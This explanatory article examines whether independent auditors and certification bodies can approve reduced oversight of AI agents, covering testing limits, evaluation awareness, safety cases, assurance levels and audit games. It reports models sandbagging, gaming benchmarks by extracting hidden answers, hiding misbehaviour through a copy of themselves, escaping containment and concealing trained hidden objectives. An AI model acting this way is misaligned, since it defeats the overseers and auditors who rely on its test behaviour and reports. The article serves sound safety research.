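# Independent auditors and certification bodies as judges of whether AI systems can be trusted with less oversight

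## What auditors and certifiers do, and what approving less oversight would require

Independent auditors and certification bodies examine accounts, products and organisations for people who must rely on them but cannot check them themselves. Accountancy firms audit company books, and testing laboratories certify electrical goods. In artificial intelligence, the trade is young and small. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) cites an estimate of a few dozen organisations worldwide. In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document in which they voluntarily pledged to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Besides testing and reviewing AI systems, such a body might have the authority to decide when people may supervise a system less closely.

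Suppose a company uses a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software. For the first few months, an engineer must read and accept every change before it takes effect. The changes turn out well but reading them takes hours, so the company starts requiring the engineer's approval only for changes to the servers that customers use. A year later, the agent deploys changes alone at night, and the engineer looks through a log in the morning. The underlying AI model may be the same throughout.

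Reduced oversight here means letting an AI system act with fewer human approvals, less monitoring or wider permissions than before. Each can change without the others. The company might keep the morning log but give the agent the password to the customer database, or it might leave the permissions alone and read only one log in fifty. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) states that an agent gains autonomy only as outside direction or oversight becomes rarer or weaker.

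How much autonomy to give an agent is a separate choice from how capable it is. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that even a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. They sort agents into five levels, named after the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. The coding agent in the example has moved most of the way to the observer level, and the company that profits from the saved hours made each decision to reduce oversight.

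### Evaluation, audit, certification and accreditation

Bogen (2025) warned in *Assessing AI* that people often use "auditing", "evaluation", "assurance" and "red-teaming" (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses) as synonyms, and that the terms risk losing their meaning. The differences matter here because anyone relying on the result would expect something different from each.

An evaluation is a test or study, with or without a pass mark, of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Evaluators typically give the system questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some evaluations measure skill at hacking or biology, and others test whether the system lies or takes actions that nobody assigned.

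In an audit, someone other than the developer checks whether stated claims or standards are met and reports a conclusion. Under ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), which sets out the international vocabulary for this work, auditors settle the requirements before they start. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors of the most advanced AI companies verify what a company claims about safety and security and also measure its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. An auditor of the coding agent might begin with the claim that it never touches customer data without approval, then check that claim against the permissions, the logs and the engineers' recollections.

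Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that a product or organisation meets a standard, on which others may rely. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) gives the example of ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for managing information security. The certifier can later suspend or withdraw the certification. Accreditation is official recognition that an auditor or certifier is fit to do its work.

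### Reporting, certifying, approving

These activities can support three different roles. A reporting body tells the developer, and perhaps the public, what it found, and somebody else decides what to do. A certifying body states that the system meets a standard, and buyers, insurers or regulators decide whether to attach consequences to the certificate. An approving authority must consent before the company reduces oversight. In the coding example, the company must keep the engineer's sign-off until the authority agrees to remove it. A certificate becomes an approval when a law or contract requires it before oversight can be reduced.

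AI evaluators today mostly report their findings. NPR describes a cycle of tests and fixes, after which the developer decides whether to release the model. METR, the best-known evaluation nonprofit, once had to correct people who took it for an auditor. It explained that its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude consisted of informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements. It had no right to tell outsiders what it found, it lacked the access a proper evaluation needs, and nobody had formally agreed that the results would inform deployment decisions.

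METR's position has become much stronger since. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026), six METR staff are now embedded at Anthropic as evaluators, and the company cannot veto their findings, though it can require narrow redactions. Their role is still to report, however. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concluded that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because a staff survey central to the argument was weak evidence about the overall level of risk. An approving authority that reached the same view could have withheld its consent, whereas METR could only publish its review.

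The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) surveys proposals for stronger roles, ranging from audits of particular uses, through private organisations that certify models, to a government body that would approve AI systems before release. Some states have already passed laws on auditors. But release is a different decision from the one in the coding example, because a company releases a model once and can then loosen supervision many times, in small steps, internally and without a launch date to alert anyone.

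### Why outsiders, and which ones

The case for having outside experts examine the private evidence and report a conclusion rests on the weaknesses of two alternatives, publishing the evidence and relying on the developer's own staff. The evidence about an AI system is largely confidential, often for good reason, since training details are valuable to rivals and a full account of the safeguards would help people defeat them. Even if everything were published, most readers could not interpret it. The developer's staff have both the access and the expertise, but their employer has an interest in the answer. Brundage and colleagues point to pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule.

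The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading developers, accepts a more guarded version of this. It agrees that third parties may confirm safety claims, add independence and supplement expertise "where appropriate", which leaves open when they should be involved.

Relying on outside assessment still requires trusting the auditor. In *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, Buck, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, uses the term "evidence-laundering", without meaning it as an insult, for reports whose conclusions rest on facts they do not state. Buck also separates generating facts (running a test, attacking a monitoring system) from analysing evidence (judging whether everything known supports the conclusion), and doubts that one organisation should do both. An approving authority would mostly need to be good at analysis. Brundage and colleagues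 found that current outside assessments consist largely of tests of what models can do and, increasingly, of how they tend to behave.

A handful of organisations recur in this field:

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that assesses risks from frontier AI. METR takes no payment for that work, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models.
- Apollo Research studies whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and will do so inside OpenAI under an agreement described by the blogger thezvi (Zvi Mowshowitz), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).
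- Transluce, which Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026), introduces as an independent nonprofit lab, studies how models behave, including towards different users.
- AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is the home of Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, and works on standards for audits.
- Faculty is the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. It leads evaluation work at Anthropic for which, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (2026) reports, Anthropic pays directly.
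- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that have tested models before release and found problems that developers then fixed.

### Competence, independence, accountability

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) lists four requirements that Anthropic has published for its own evaluators: expertise, independence, access and freedom to publish. An auditor or certifier should meet roughly the same requirements before it is allowed to approve reduced oversight, with some regrouping and one large addition.

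Technical competence consists of expertise and access. Auditors need to know how a test can mislead, for instance when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. They also need to see the logs, because without them even an expert is guessing.

An independent body must be able to reach an unwelcome conclusion and say so, so independence includes the freedom to publish. ISO/IEC distinguishes independence, which is freedom from another's control, from impartiality, which is freedom from bias or conflicts of interest. An approving body needs both. By the same definitions, an assessment by a consultant who acts for a company and under its control counts as the company assessing itself. Reuters reports that experts have raised a milder form of this concern about current arrangements, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. Independence is also hard to combine with competence.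 Robin Bloomfield, a safety specialist with a background in nuclear power, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with those they assess.

Approving less oversight also requires that someone can hold the body accountable for a wrong approval, through damages, dismissal or the loss of its accreditation. None of Anthropic's four requirements covers this. The gap is tolerable for a body that only reports, since readers can discount a poor report. An approval is harder to discount, because other people's exposure to risk changes once the company acts on it. ISO/IEC notes that a statement of conformity carries no legal guarantee of its own, so a certificate alone does not provide this accountability. Brundage and colleagues want governments to enforce consequences for negligent or misleading audits, and propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke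 accreditation.

An approving body can go wrong in two directions. It can approve a system that should stay supervised, or refuse one that merits more freedom. Some invented figures show where the line between them falls. Say the engineer's review of the coding agent costs $200,000 a year, and one bad unsupervised deployment would cost $20 million. If *C* is the yearly cost of review, *L* the loss from a failure, and Δ*p* the amount by which dropping the review raises the yearly chance of that failure, then dropping it pays only when

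Δ*p* × *L* < *C*

which here means an added risk below one percentage point. At half a point, refusal is the mistake; at two points, approval is. So the body has to tell half a percent from two percent for a system that may never yet have worked alone, and that is a severe demand on its competence. The sum also hides who pays. The company saves the $200,000, while much of the $20 million may fall on its customers.

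Refusal has drawbacks beyond the engineer's salary. Feng and colleagues point out that users who stop paying attention start rubber-stamping, and that a person's intervention can make the result worse when the material is very complex. A refusal may therefore preserve supervision that has little value. A wrong refusal is also harder to notice than a wrong approval, because nobody sees how the agent would have done alone, while a wrong approval may lead to an incident with victims. A certifier will learn to refuse if it is held accountable only for its approvals, and to approve if its income depends on satisfied applicants.

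### Autonomy certificates

The same paper by Feng and colleagues comes closest to directly proposing such a body. Their "autonomy certificate" is a digital document that sets the maximum level, on their five-level scale, at which an agent may operate. It applies to a stated technical setup (model, prompts and tools) and environment, and it accompanies the agent's metadata so that other developers and agents can read it.

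A third party would issue the certificate. The paper suggests a government agency such as the UK AISI, a nonprofit such as METR, or a commercial firm. The developer would give the issuer a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at the claimed level and no higher. The issuer would then run its own private evaluations against the objectives in that case. If the agent met them, the issuer would grant the certificate. If not, the developer would revise the agent or the case and try again. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have to repeat the procedure, perhaps faster if the change is minor.

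One proposed way to find an agent's level is an "assisted evaluation." The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as an observer-level agent. If it falls short, a person or another AI system begins to help, at first only by approving or rejecting actions, then by giving advice, and so on up to full involvement. The agent's level is determined by the least help it needs to reach the chosen success rate.

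This measures how much help an agent needs, not how much supervision it should have. With a threshold of 95 per cent, an agent that fails harmlessly in five tasks out of a hundred gets the same level as one that deletes a database in each of those five. The autonomy case has a similar limit. From a certificate at the approver level, a buyer would learn that the coding agent stops for sign-off before consequential actions, but not whether its work between those stops is sound. Feng and colleagues say that an autonomy case does not prove safety. They suggest that it could form part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An authority asked to remove the engineer's sign-off would need the full safety case.

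The proposal also gives much more detail about procedure than about the issuer. Feng and colleagues name candidates for the role, but they do not say who would pay them, whether a developer rejected by one could apply to another, or what would happen to an issuer whose certificate proved wrong.

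## What testing can establish about an AI system

Most of the evidence now available for certifying an AI system for more autonomy comes from tests. Tests are good at exposing flaws. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the planned release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results in internal testing. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes the company's head of safety systems explaining that the model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken, and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user. A few clear transcripts can establish that a model sometimes deceives people. If the same tests had found nothing, OpenAI would have learned much less, because the model might still have deceived people in situations that nobody had tried.

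A decision to reduce oversight needs the harder result, that serious failures are absent or at least rare enough to live with.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Clean trials do put a ceiling on how often a system fails. If the chance of failure in each trial is *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of getting through *n* of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

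(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the system fails less than 1% of the time. That 1% is 3 divided by the number of trials, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

An agent that performs a million actions a day will perform about 3.65 billion in ten years. If its owner will tolerate one disaster in that time, the tolerable failure rate is one in 3.65 billion. To bring 3/*n* down to that rate, the tester needs about 11 billion trials without a disaster, or thirty years of the agent's normal work. A single disaster during testing would raise the requirement to roughly 17 billion trials.

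In simulation, a thousand copies working in parallel would get through 11 billion actions in eleven days instead of thirty years. But the formula holds only if the trials are independent and represent real use, and simulated trials would probably meet neither condition. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistake in the same situation, so a billion routine edits provide very little more evidence than the first million. And a disaster may well come from a combination of circumstances that the simulation's designers left out.

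Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents, with flight-control software that was supposed to fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) showed that testing could not demonstrate such a rate in any practical amount of time. The paper also examined a popular workaround, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the versions vote on each output. The gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently, and the paper argued that no feasible experiment could confirm that they do.

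Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* by asking how confident an observer should be in a program's reliability. Someone who has watched a program run for *t* hours without failing, and knows nothing else about it, should give it only an even chance of running for another *t* hours without failing. They also considered other evidence, such as the developer's record on earlier products, and found that it could not close the gap between this level of confidence and ultrahigh dependability. Testing works well for establishing more modest levels of reliability.

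The coding agent from the earlier example is somewhere in between. Dropping the engineer's review saved money overall only if it raised the yearly chance of a $20 million failure by less than one percentage point. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this takes 300 years of unsupervised work without such a failure, or one year for 300 copies. A large company might manage to run that many copies, but it would have to drop the engineer's review for all of them before knowing whether it should.

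### Models that recognise the test

The arithmetic so far assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. Many AI models can tell that they are being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness, and may change their behaviour as a result. A model might hide a bad tendency, or it might sandbag, which means deliberately underperforming to look less capable.

Bayes' rule shows how much this can cost an auditor. Picture 1,000 models, of which 100 (10%) are untrustworthy, and a test that 95% of trustworthy models pass. If only 10% of the untrustworthy models pass, the 865 passes come from 855 trustworthy models and 10 untrustworthy ones. An auditor who learns that a model passed should lower the probability that it is untrustworthy from 10% to about 1.2%. Now let the untrustworthy models recognise the test and behave well for its duration, so that 90% of them pass. Of 945 passes,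 90 now come from untrustworthy models, and the probability falls only to about 9.5%. In symbols, with *U* for untrustworthy and *T* for trustworthy:

P(*U* | pass) = P(pass | *U*) P(*U*) / [P(pass | *U*) P(*U*) + P(pass | *T*) P(*T*)]

Repeating the weakened test helps little. Even ten independent passes would lower the 10% only to about 6%, so together they are far weaker evidence than one pass on the original test. The passes would not be independent, since a model that recognises one test will probably recognise others like it.

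*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models could tell 413 transcripts of evaluations from 333 transcripts of real use. It measured this by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen evaluation transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also recognise evaluations. However, *EvalDetectBench* measured what models can tell when asked, and a model might have this ability without ever using it unprompted.

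There is some evidence that models behave differently when they think they are being tested. For the system card of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during behavioural audits and had a judge model score each transcript. The scores indicated that in 43% of transcripts the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about the direction or size of the change in behaviour.

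The direction matters a good deal, and the available results conflict. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task designed to tempt them into cheating, then added one line stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate dropped from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2's drop is close to the bad case in the Bayes example, although peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

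Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite at OpenAI. They compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in a safety test and in comparable situations in real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Performance seems to have depended on what a model thought the test was for. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it concerned respect for warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they thought it tested resistance to malicious instructions hidden in their material. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, while telling it the right or wrong purpose strongly affected the results. The test cases matched the real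 ones only roughly, so the exact size of the gap should be treated with some caution.

An auditor therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by lowering every score slightly. In the Bayes example, if half of the trustworthy models misread the test and failed it, while 90% of the untrustworthy ones passed, then a pass should raise the auditor's estimate of the probability that a model is untrustworthy from 10% to about 17%.

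There is also no reliable way yet to tell when a model has recognised a test. Some models mention it in their written reasoning, but others may notice and write nothing. Asking the model afterwards is not reliable either, as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out, because the answer does not show whether the model had recognised the test while it was working. Researchers can instead examine the model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports traces of the distinction between tests and ordinary use in all six open models studied. In one model family, whose developers had published its training stages, the traces were present before any fine-tuning, so safety training can't be their only source. Anthropic accepts that its models may notice tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari in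 *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

More realistic tests should help for a while. But Infobae reports that OpenAI finds each generation of models is better at spotting the artificial parts of a test, and that models can recognize even simulations built from real conversations when the simulated tools return inconsistent answers.

### METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol

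Capability tests have a related problem because a model that identifies a test can look for the answers. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model recognised a web-research benchmark and decrypted its answer key.

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The model cheated in more tasks than any public model METR had run on the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests checked.

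The result depended almost entirely on what METR did with the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That inference seems reasonable, but it is much less independent than a measurement of METR's own would have been.

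METR's remarks on the model's conduct perhaps matter more for reduced oversight. The model had some obvious bad tendencies, including concealing its misbehaviour. In some of the incidents that OpenAI shared, it tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR found it reassuring that these tendencies were so visible, because a company able to catch them would probably catch worse ones. METR might worry more if a future model showed far fewer faults, since training might have taught it to evade detection. METR considers it impossible to settle the matter in a traditional evaluation before release, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

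### Safety cases

One reply to these difficulties is to ask for a full safety case, so that the decision does not rest on a single test score. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to older safety-critical industries. The developer breaks the main claim into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each, so that a reviewer can see what each piece of evidence supports and challenge the weakest.

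The questions Apollo Research has agreed to examine inside OpenAI illustrate the smaller claims. As thezvi reports, Apollo will assess whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers, whether strong tests bring out subversion, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. Evaluation awareness mostly weakens the evidence from tests. Training records and logs of internal use don't depend on the model mistaking a test for real use, so they can still provide evidence when test results are unreliable.

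Combining evidence can also mislead, however. If a model misbehaves in one task in 10,000 and the monitor misses one case of misbehaviour in 100, unnoticed misbehaviour occurs once in a million tasks, provided that the two failures are unrelated. They may be closely related, because a model that is working against its developer has a reason to evade the monitor in exactly the tasks where it misbehaves. Butler and Finelli's objection to voting programs applies with more force here, because any correlation between those programs' failures was unintentional.

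OpenAI set out its own approach on 29 September 2026, in guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three parts:

- Alignment training aims to stop rewarding models for cheating, with cleaner training tasks and penalties for exploiting the test environment.
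- Containment keeps models in isolated environments that the company attacks repeatedly to find gaps.
- Monitoring includes live alerts, automatic pauses and tamper-proof transcripts.

OpenAI also recommended that developers track how often models recognise tests and set thresholds beyond which work must stop. It advised against showing automated graders a model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model graded on its reasoning may learn to disguise it.

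OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only training, but the decision about the coding agent arises in deployment. By November, the company reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to release. The reviewers named there are an internal advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* describes a plan to also let outside organisations assess safety cases at each of these stages.

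In its 2024 sketches of safety cases, Anthropic wrote that a safety case would ideally conclude with a bound on the probability of catastrophe, but it doubted that anyone could mathematically guarantee an AI system's safety in the real world. Without such a bound, an approving authority can check whether the argument is coherent but not whether the remaining risk is half a percent or two percent.

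### The four AI Assurance Levels

A safety case also depends on the honesty of the company that writes it. Brundage and colleagues propose addressing this with AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much an auditor has checked rather than taken on trust.

| Level | Access and duration | What the auditor assumes | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several model versions through an interface, some private documents, key staff interviews | The company's statements are largely true | $300,000 to $600,000 |
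| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to internals, samples of training logs, incident records, interviews across departments | The samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models, authority to examine any system or decision | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
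| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections by separate teams | No evasion technique exists that well-funded designers failed to foresee | Several million dollars a year |

METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol looks much like an AAL-1 audit. METR used the model through an interface, could read its raw reasoning, and received written answers from OpenAI to its questions. An audit at this level can find dangerous abilities that show up under standard methods. It cannot find abilities that take sophisticated effort to bring out, or anything the company conceals. At AAL-2, auditors repeat some of the company's own tests, check that the model they examined is the one in use, and use the model's internals to help look for sandbagging. Experiments with deliberately planted flaws show roughly how much this extra access helps.

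In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year if companies invested in it. They described AAL-3 as at least very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible for now, but thought these could become achievable in early and late 2027, respectively, if serious investment began soon.

An AAL-3 auditor would need proof of which training runs used the company's computing power, automatic detection of undisclosed training, and thorough research into what goes on inside the models. AAL-4 adds hardware that can attest to what it has run, and record-keeping software that has been formally proved correct. AAL-3 also calls for several accredited auditors working for years, paid by someone other than the audited company (perhaps from a pooled fund), and for an oversight body that can inspect the audit itself. Both the accreditation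 and the oversight body are still only proposals.

Even then, the levels mainly measure protection against a careless or dishonest company. An AAL-3 audit could establish with high confidence that a developer had followed its procedures and hidden nothing, yet both the developer and the auditor could still be unaware of a flaw in the model. Brundage and colleagues list unknown weaknesses in alignment techniques among the uncertainties that remain at AAL-3. Testing would also still require 11 billion trials, whatever level of access the auditor had.

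### Narrow permissions or a general verdict

An audit at the levels now achievable can support a decision such as letting a coding agent deploy changes without an engineer's sign-off for three months, with no access to customer data and under a monitor that can halt it. The sign-off would be required again if the monitor failed or the model changed. The audit can't support a broader claim that the agent is trustworthy.

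The main argument for limited permissions is that granting them requires much less evidence. Suppose automatic rollback and the lack of access to customer data cap the worst loss at $1 million instead of $20 million. Dropping the $200,000 review then pays as long as it adds less than 20 percentage points to the yearly chance of failure. By the 3/*n* rule, fifteen years of work without a failure are enough to show this, compared with 300 if the worst loss were $20 million. The agent's work during the three months also produces records of real use, which are valuable because Hsu and Arnesen found that behaviour in tests differs substantially from behaviour in real use.

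There is also some evidence that monitoring works. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI used its newer monitoring in a replay of the July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their isolated environment, more than 30 hours before the point at which they had breached Hugging Face. OpenAI also replayed internal sessions in which a model had misbehaved, and found that its new safeguards caught considerably more than before and missed only low-severity actions. In both replays, OpenAI was testing its own monitors on incidents it already knew about. A live case from September is better evidence. When a model reached the internet, the monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began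 reviewing the alert three minutes later.

Eighteen minutes is a quick response for people, but an agent that performs a million actions a day performs 12,500 in that time. If one of them publishes private data, withdrawing the agent's permission afterwards won't make the data private again. The monitor may also become less effective as the agent becomes more capable. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's leaders for limits on AI capabilities that would loosen as confidence in safety methods grew. They want the criteria for passing the first limit to focus on how well people can monitor a model, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as capabilities rise. A model that hides its aims could also behave well until it received a permission worth abusing, so its clean record under narrow permissions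 would be very weak evidence that it could be trusted with broader ones.

Small permissions also add up. A company that has extended an AI system's permissions four times and then dismissed its reviewers will find it hard to refuse a fifth extension or revoke the earlier ones, regardless of the contract's terms.

Some might find the limited reading too timid, since people license doctors and pilots after a finite number of examinations, without 11 billion clean trials, and METR did reach a general conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol. But METR concluded that the model *could not* do something, which is easier to support than the claim that a capable model will not do it, and which grows weaker as models improve. The comparison with doctors is a better objection, but a doctor's examiners know a great deal about how people generally behave after the examination, and a bad doctor, unlike an AI model,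 can't run as a thousand copies. The case for narrow permissions doesn't seem to depend on these doubts when the company can undo the system's actions, because a mistaken approval does little harm and is soon discovered. If an action can't be undone, being able to revoke permission offers no protection, and the engineer's approval should remain until someone has much stronger evidence than a clean audit.

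## Experiments with flaws planted in AI models

When an auditor reports that a model has no serious hidden flaw, usually nobody can check the report, because nobody knows which flaws the model has. Researchers address this with audit games, in which a red team trains a flaw into a model and a blue team examines the model without knowing what the flaw is. The red team knows the flaw, so it can check whether the blue team's report is right. These games give the most direct evidence so far of how good auditors are at finding flaws and how much their access to the model matters.

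### A hidden objective at Anthropic

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game, published in March 2025 as *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* recounts that they gave a version of Claude the objective of pleasing reward models, which are programs that score an AI model's answers during training as a stand-in for human judgement. The researchers invented 52 biases for reward models, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong.

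Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, later repeated the three training stages on an open model. They first trained it on made-up documents describing the biases, then rewarded it for exploiting most of them. The model also exploited the few they had held back, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just a list of tricks. Finally, they trained it to conceal the objective when questioned. Concealment was consistent with the objective, because one of the invented biases was a very low score for any answer admitting that flawed training might have affected the model.

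In the original game, four teams had a few days to work out what was wrong with the model. Three had its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and samples of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth had only an API, an interface for sending the model text and reading its answers, and failed despite extensive efforts.

The API team could question the model for as long as it liked, but it couldn't search the training data, where documents spelled out the biases, or look at the model's internal activity. A team with only this access might notice chocolate in a recipe where it didn't belong, but it would have to guess what connected this to dozens of other small oddities, using only the answers of a model trained to hide the connection.

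One successful method used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features that people can often interpret. Some features became active when the model was considering its objective, even during innocent conversations. Another method made the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The researchers had trained the model to keep the secret only when writing as the assistant, so the messages it wrote as the user sometimes revealed it.

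Sheshadri and colleagues reported that this happened in only 1.2% of samples, while asking the model to continue a third-person description of itself worked in 11.4%. In their replication, both methods almost never worked once the concealment training was finished. An auditor can't count on such a leak, because it depends on details of the training that the auditor may not know.

The result is striking, but it comes from only four teams. If one team was going to fail through bad luck or lack of skill, whatever its access, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the API team. The other three had both weights and data, so their success doesn't show which of the two made the difference. Every team examined a model that had a hidden objective, so the game could not measure false alarms.

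### The sandbagging game at the UK AI Security Institute

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added harmless models to the game. Its red team prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three that were harmless. The sandbaggers had learned to make the ordinary mistakes of a weaker model under certain conditions. The red team also gave some models distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives, to make innocent behaviour look suspicious.

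The blue team had three to four people and access to the weights of all five models. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine internal activity. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. Its estimates counted as correct if they gave a sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and a benign model no more than 50%.

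| Model | What it was | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25%, missed | 96%, caught |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking tests only | 93%, caught | 49%, missed |
| Baobab | Benign, with odd double negatives | 92%, false alarm | 92%, false alarm |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switched language | 91%, false alarm | 49%, cleared |
| Yew | Benign, a small model padded to look larger | 95%, false alarm | 95%, false alarm |

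The blue team classified one of five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Random guessing would have got two or three right on average. After the first phase, the team wrote that Cedar was the only model it was confident should be deployed. The scoring rules probably led the team to exaggerate its probabilities, but it also misclassified most of the models in both phases.

The oddest false alarm was Yew, a copy of the weak model that the blue team already had as a trusted reference, with extra layers that did nothing. The team expected a model of its apparent size to do better, and mistook its lack of ability for deceit. An automated transcript reader made a similar mistake with Baobab when it suggested that the model had deliberately scored close to half on a science test (49.9%) to look unremarkable.

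The methods differed a good deal in how well they worked:

- Reading transcripts turned up nothing suspicious in Cedar and plenty in the benign models. It had worked better in a trial game with simpler models, where the team caught one sandbagger of two and raised no false alarms.
- Prompting lay behind most of the first-phase verdicts. The team looked for prompts that raised a model's scores by a surprising amount, and an 8-point rise on the hacking tests helped it catch Oak. But some benign models improved more than Cedar did, in some cases after apparently irrelevant prompts.
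- Probes, which are simple classifiers trained to recognise signs of deception in a model's internal activity, correctly pointed to Cedar. Double negatives also set them off, however, and the team didn't trust them enough to follow them.
- Training a model on a single correct solution brought both sandbaggers up to full performance on the task in question. This is how the team caught Cedar. It ran out of time to try the method on hacking tasks, where later analysis found that it would have raised Oak's score by 35 percentage points.

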